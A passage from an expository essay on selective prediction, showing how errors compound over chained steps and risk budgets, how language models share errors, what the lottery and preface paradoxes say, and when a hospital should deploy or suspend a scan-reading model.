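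A shared check can also link decisions. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) consider a data scientist who fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. If a model does several consecutive steps, she checks only the final output. Suppose each check takes 30 minutes, the model gets the analysis and report right 90% of the time, and it tries again after each failure. The expected checking time is 33 minutes. If the model also fetches the data, with a separate 90% chance of success, the expected time rises to 37 minutes.

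Now suppose she could fetch the data herself in 10 minutes, while checking the model's data separately would take 15. She is faster at that step in isolation, but adding it to the model's chain takes only 4 more minutes. Demirer and colleagues' data on occupations fit this account. Steps done by AI tend to be adjacent, and AI is more likely to do similar steps in occupations where it also does the neighbouring ones. This evidence is indirect, because a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

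### When the errors differ

Information about individual steps can become useful again when some are much safer than others, but a large difference in error rates isn't always enough. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 steps are hard, with a 40% error rate, and the other 900 have a 1% error rate. With additive losses, separating the easy inputs from the hard ones was well worth it at these error rates. Here, abstaining on just the hard steps would leave a 0.01% chance of a correct proof, so the best policy is still to abstain on everything.

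If the error rate on the easy steps were 1 in 100,000, abstaining on just the hard ones would leave a 99% chance of a correct proof. The expected value would be 4,855, compared with 4,000 for abstaining on everything and almost nothing for accepting everything. Abstaining on just the hard steps is the best of these policies only when the easy steps' error rate is below about 1 in 4,500.

When every abstention carries the same penalty, the best policy never accepts a step that is more likely to be wrong than one it leaves to the mathematician, because swapping the two would raise the chance of a correct proof without increasing the total penalty. So a selector only has to rank the steps, as it does when losses are summed. But choosing the cut-off requires comparing the whole project's value at each of the 1,001 possible cut-offs.

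### Spreading a risk budget

Small accepted risks add up quickly. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each of 25 actions had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion during the episode would be $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. Keeping the total risk to 10% requires limiting the risk of each action to about 0.42%. In Christiano's problem, a day is bad if any of its 100,000 answers is unacceptable, so keeping the chance of a bad day to 1% requires an error rate of about 1 in 10 million.

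Even without the independence these calculations assume, the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances (*Boole's inequality*). One can therefore choose a total risk and divide it among the inputs. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this to replace a joint safety constraint on a controller with a separate constraint for each possible violation.

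The simplest way to divide a total failure probability is equally. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor risks from AI, spreads it evenly over three kinds of risk and every future step. With a total of 5% over 100 steps, each kind of risk is allowed a 1 in 6,000 chance of failure at each step. The paper notes that an equal split is easy to use but may be inefficient.

Splitting the risk budget equally can be inefficient. Suppose the proof has 1,000 steps and a total risk budget of 1%, so each step's share is 1 in 100,000. Half the steps have an error rate of 1 in a million, and the other half 1.5 in 100,000. An equal split sends the riskier half to the mathematician, although accepting all 1,000 steps would have a total risk of only 0.8%.

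It would be better to accept the safest steps first and continue until the budget runs out. This amounts to putting a price $\lambda$ on risk and accepting an input when

$$\lambda\, e(x) < c(x)$$

with $\lambda$ just high enough to keep the total within the budget. This is the local rule again, with the loss from an error now determined by the budget for the whole.

Sometimes nobody knows at the start how much risk each part needs. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) plans routes for several agents that share a risk budget. The method can begin with equal shares, find the minimum risk each failing agent needs, and transfer that amount from agents with risk to spare.

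In a navigation experiment in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), the shorter route passed through a zone with a 16% chance of contact. Tightening the budget from a permitted contact rate of 30% to 2% raised the average journey cost from 22.41 to 33.99. The average contact rate stayed within the budget at every setting, but individual runs could exceed it at the intermediate settings, so a budget that limits only an average doesn't protect every project.

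### Errors that come together

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 1 however the errors are related, but the chance of getting through without any varies enormously:

| Relation between the errors | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one answer is always wrong | 100% | 1 |
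| Independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| All the answers fail together | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A project that needs every answer to be right does better when errors coincide. If the proof's 1% errors always occurred together, accepting all the steps would have a 99% chance of success and an expected value of 4,950, more than the 4,000 from abstaining on everything. A hospital whose losses add up has the same expected loss in every row, but in the last row it has a long run of good results followed by a disaster.

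Zhenpeng Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured such a relation in a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. If the stages have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both are wrong in a share $q_{12}$ of cases, the chance of at least one error is exactly

$$p_1 + p_2 - q_{12}$$

The correlation between the stages' errors averaged 0.30, apparently because the same inputs were hard for both. If each stage has a 5% error rate, that correlation reduces the chance of at least one error from 9.75% to 8.3%.

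With three or more stages, knowing how often each pair fails together isn't enough to determine the chance of at least one error. Li gives an example with three stages, each wrong half the time, where any two are both wrong 27% of the time. The chance of at least one error could be 73% or 96%. In the first case, errors usually come in twos. In the second, there is usually just one error, but all three stages fail together 27% of the time. To find out which case applies, one has to audit the results of the whole chain.

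In contrast, common causes make failure more likely in a system with backups, which fails only when every part fails. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* covers the *beta-factor model*, in which a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components. Suppose two programs are each wrong on 1% of scans. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 scan in 10,000. If a tenth of each program's errors come from a cause that makes both wrong, that rises to about 11 in 10,000.

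Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers.

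*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models' errors are about the same size, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15%. Averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 53%.

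This is a problem for selectors that treat agreement between models as a sign of accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers have studied a similar conflict between accepting claims one by one and accepting them together. In the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, a fair lottery has, say, 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is high enough to accept that ticket 1 will lose, we should accept the same about every other ticket. But together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false. This is the first row of the table of errors, where one error is guaranteed but nobody knows where it is.

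In David Makinson's *preface paradox*, from 1965, an author has checked and believes every claim in a book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each belief seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. The book could be free of errors, whereas in the lottery one belief must be false. But if the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000.

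The paradoxes rely on the assumptions that high probability is enough for acceptance, that anyone who accepts two claims should also accept their conjunction, and that nobody should accept a contradiction. Kyburg gave up the assumption about conjunctions. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, also judges it unreliable under uncertainty, but partly restores it as a "lossy" rule. He accepts that holding inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and looks for criteria to tell when it is.

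Boole's inequality says that the chance that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of its claims' chances of error. If each claim has a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2% for two claims and 10% for ten. Short arguments therefore remain fairly safe, but long ones may not. Critics can reply that giving up conjunction undermines ordinary reasoning, since we often have to combine several beliefs to reach a conclusion.

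Others deny that high probability is enough to justify accepting a claim. Pollock (1986), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, argues that any rule for accepting claims based on their probability has to account for the preface case. He handles the lottery with "collective defeat". There are equally good arguments that each ticket will lose, but they can't all succeed, so none of them justifies belief. This preserves conjunction and consistency, but it means that we can't accept that a given ticket will lose, however large the lottery. It also has to treat the preface differently, or the author would have to give up every claim in the book.

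Another reply is to raise the threshold for accepting each claim as the number of claims grows, much as a risk budget does. This is appropriate for a decision whose success depends on all the claims. As a rule for belief it seems odd, because whether I may believe one claim would depend on how many others I believe.

Finally, one can stop treating acceptance as a kind of belief, keep only the probabilities, and choose actions by their expected results. This fits selective prediction best, because accepting a prediction there means using it for a particular purpose. A hospital can treat 1,000 patients, each based on their own diagnosis, and still refuse to bet that all 1,000 diagnoses are right. The danger is that somebody may later combine the accepted predictions for a purpose that needs them all to be correct, such as a proof that uses each one as a step.

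### Whether to deploy a model, and when to withdraw it

Some decisions concern a whole model even when its errors can be counted one by one. A hospital has to buy the software, train its staff and connect the program to its records before the program reads any scans. In the earlier example, where an error was as bad as 10 abstentions, the local rule's loss was equal to 190 abstentions per 1,000 inputs, compared with 1,000 for rejecting everything. If each abstention means one reading by a person, the rule saves the equivalent of 0.81 readings per scan, so a deployment that costs as much as 20,000 readings pays for itself after about 25,000 scans.

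A hospital should therefore judge the model and its selector together, as it would use them. It also needs evidence about the particular system it has. Li distinguishes the risk of that system from the average risk over all the ways its calibration might have turned out. Standard conformal guarantees cover the average, so they don't show that the hospital's own system is safe enough.

Auditing one system takes more data as its true risk gets closer to the limit. If the limit is 10% and the true risk is 7.3%, a hospital needs about 1,200 audited cases for a 95% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the system passes. If the margin is half as large, it needs about 5,000.

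Withdrawal becomes the obvious choice when a single fault may affect both the predictions and the scores that are supposed to flag bad ones. Suppose a software update may have corrupted the way the program reads images. If it has, the program is wrong on half of all scans, whatever its confidence. Let $s$ be the probability of this fault. On a scan that normally has a 1% error rate, the chance of error is now

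$$(1-s)\times 1\% + s \times 50\%$$

When an error is as bad as 10 abstentions, this exceeds the 10% threshold once $s$ is above about 18%. The local rule then abstains even on the easiest scans, which has the same result as withdrawing the program. But this happens only if someone includes the possible fault in the calculation, because the program's own score would still be 1%.

A fault this widespread is easy to check for. Suppose a radiologist reads seven easy scans and finds that the program got them all right. A faulty program would have less than a 1% chance of doing this, so a 20% probability that the program has the fault would fall to about 0.2%. This test could easily miss a fault that affects only rare scans.

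Li's experiments include a fault of this kind. When he used classifiers calibrated on one dataset to classify real traffic from another, their prediction sets never contained the correct label in any of the 12 tests, even though the classifiers' top answers were right up to 78% of the time. But 96–100% of the prediction sets were empty, which an operator could notice without knowing any correct answers. A system that abstained whenever a set didn't contain exactly one label would have referred nearly every case to a person. Other faults could make a model confidently wrong without any such warning.

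Nuclear regulators look for shared faults before a system goes into use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* explains how to evaluate whether digital safety systems have enough diversity and layers of defence against hidden defects that could make several parts fail together. A hospital's equivalent is a check that doesn't depend on the model or anything trained in the same way, such as a radiologist's reading of randomly chosen scans.

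### Combining the two decisions

The decision about the whole model can determine the rule for decisions about single inputs. Before deployment, the hospital chooses which scanners and patients the program may handle, how much total risk to allow, and what evidence would make it suspend the program. The allowed risk determines the weight $\lambda$, and the selector then compares $\lambda\, e(x)$ with $c(x)$ at each scan while the program is in service.

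Results from single scans can then help the hospital decide whether to keep using the program. Suppose radiologists re-read 200 randomly chosen accepted scans every month. With a 1% error rate, they should find about two errors. If the hospital suspends the program whenever they find eight or more, at that rate it will do so needlessly about once in 80 years. If a fault raises the error rate to 6%, they have a 92% chance of finding eight or more in the first month.

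This works only if the fallback can handle every input during a suspension. A hospital that normally sends 100 of every 1,000 scans to its radiologists would have to send all 1,000. It would need to keep spare capacity or accept long delays, so abstaining on all 1,000 scans can cost far more than 1,000 times the usual cost of one abstention.

Accepting more predictions now may also weaken the human fallback later. In Ide's model, novices learn by doing routine work alongside experts. Automating more of that work raises output immediately, but it can leave fewer novices learning from the best experts, which makes the next generation less skilled. This result is theoretical, and it can reverse if automation lets the best experts take on more novices in total. But if radiologists learn on the easy scans that a program now reads, automating more of those scans may leave the hospital with less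 skilled radiologists in ten years to read the hard scans on which the program abstains.
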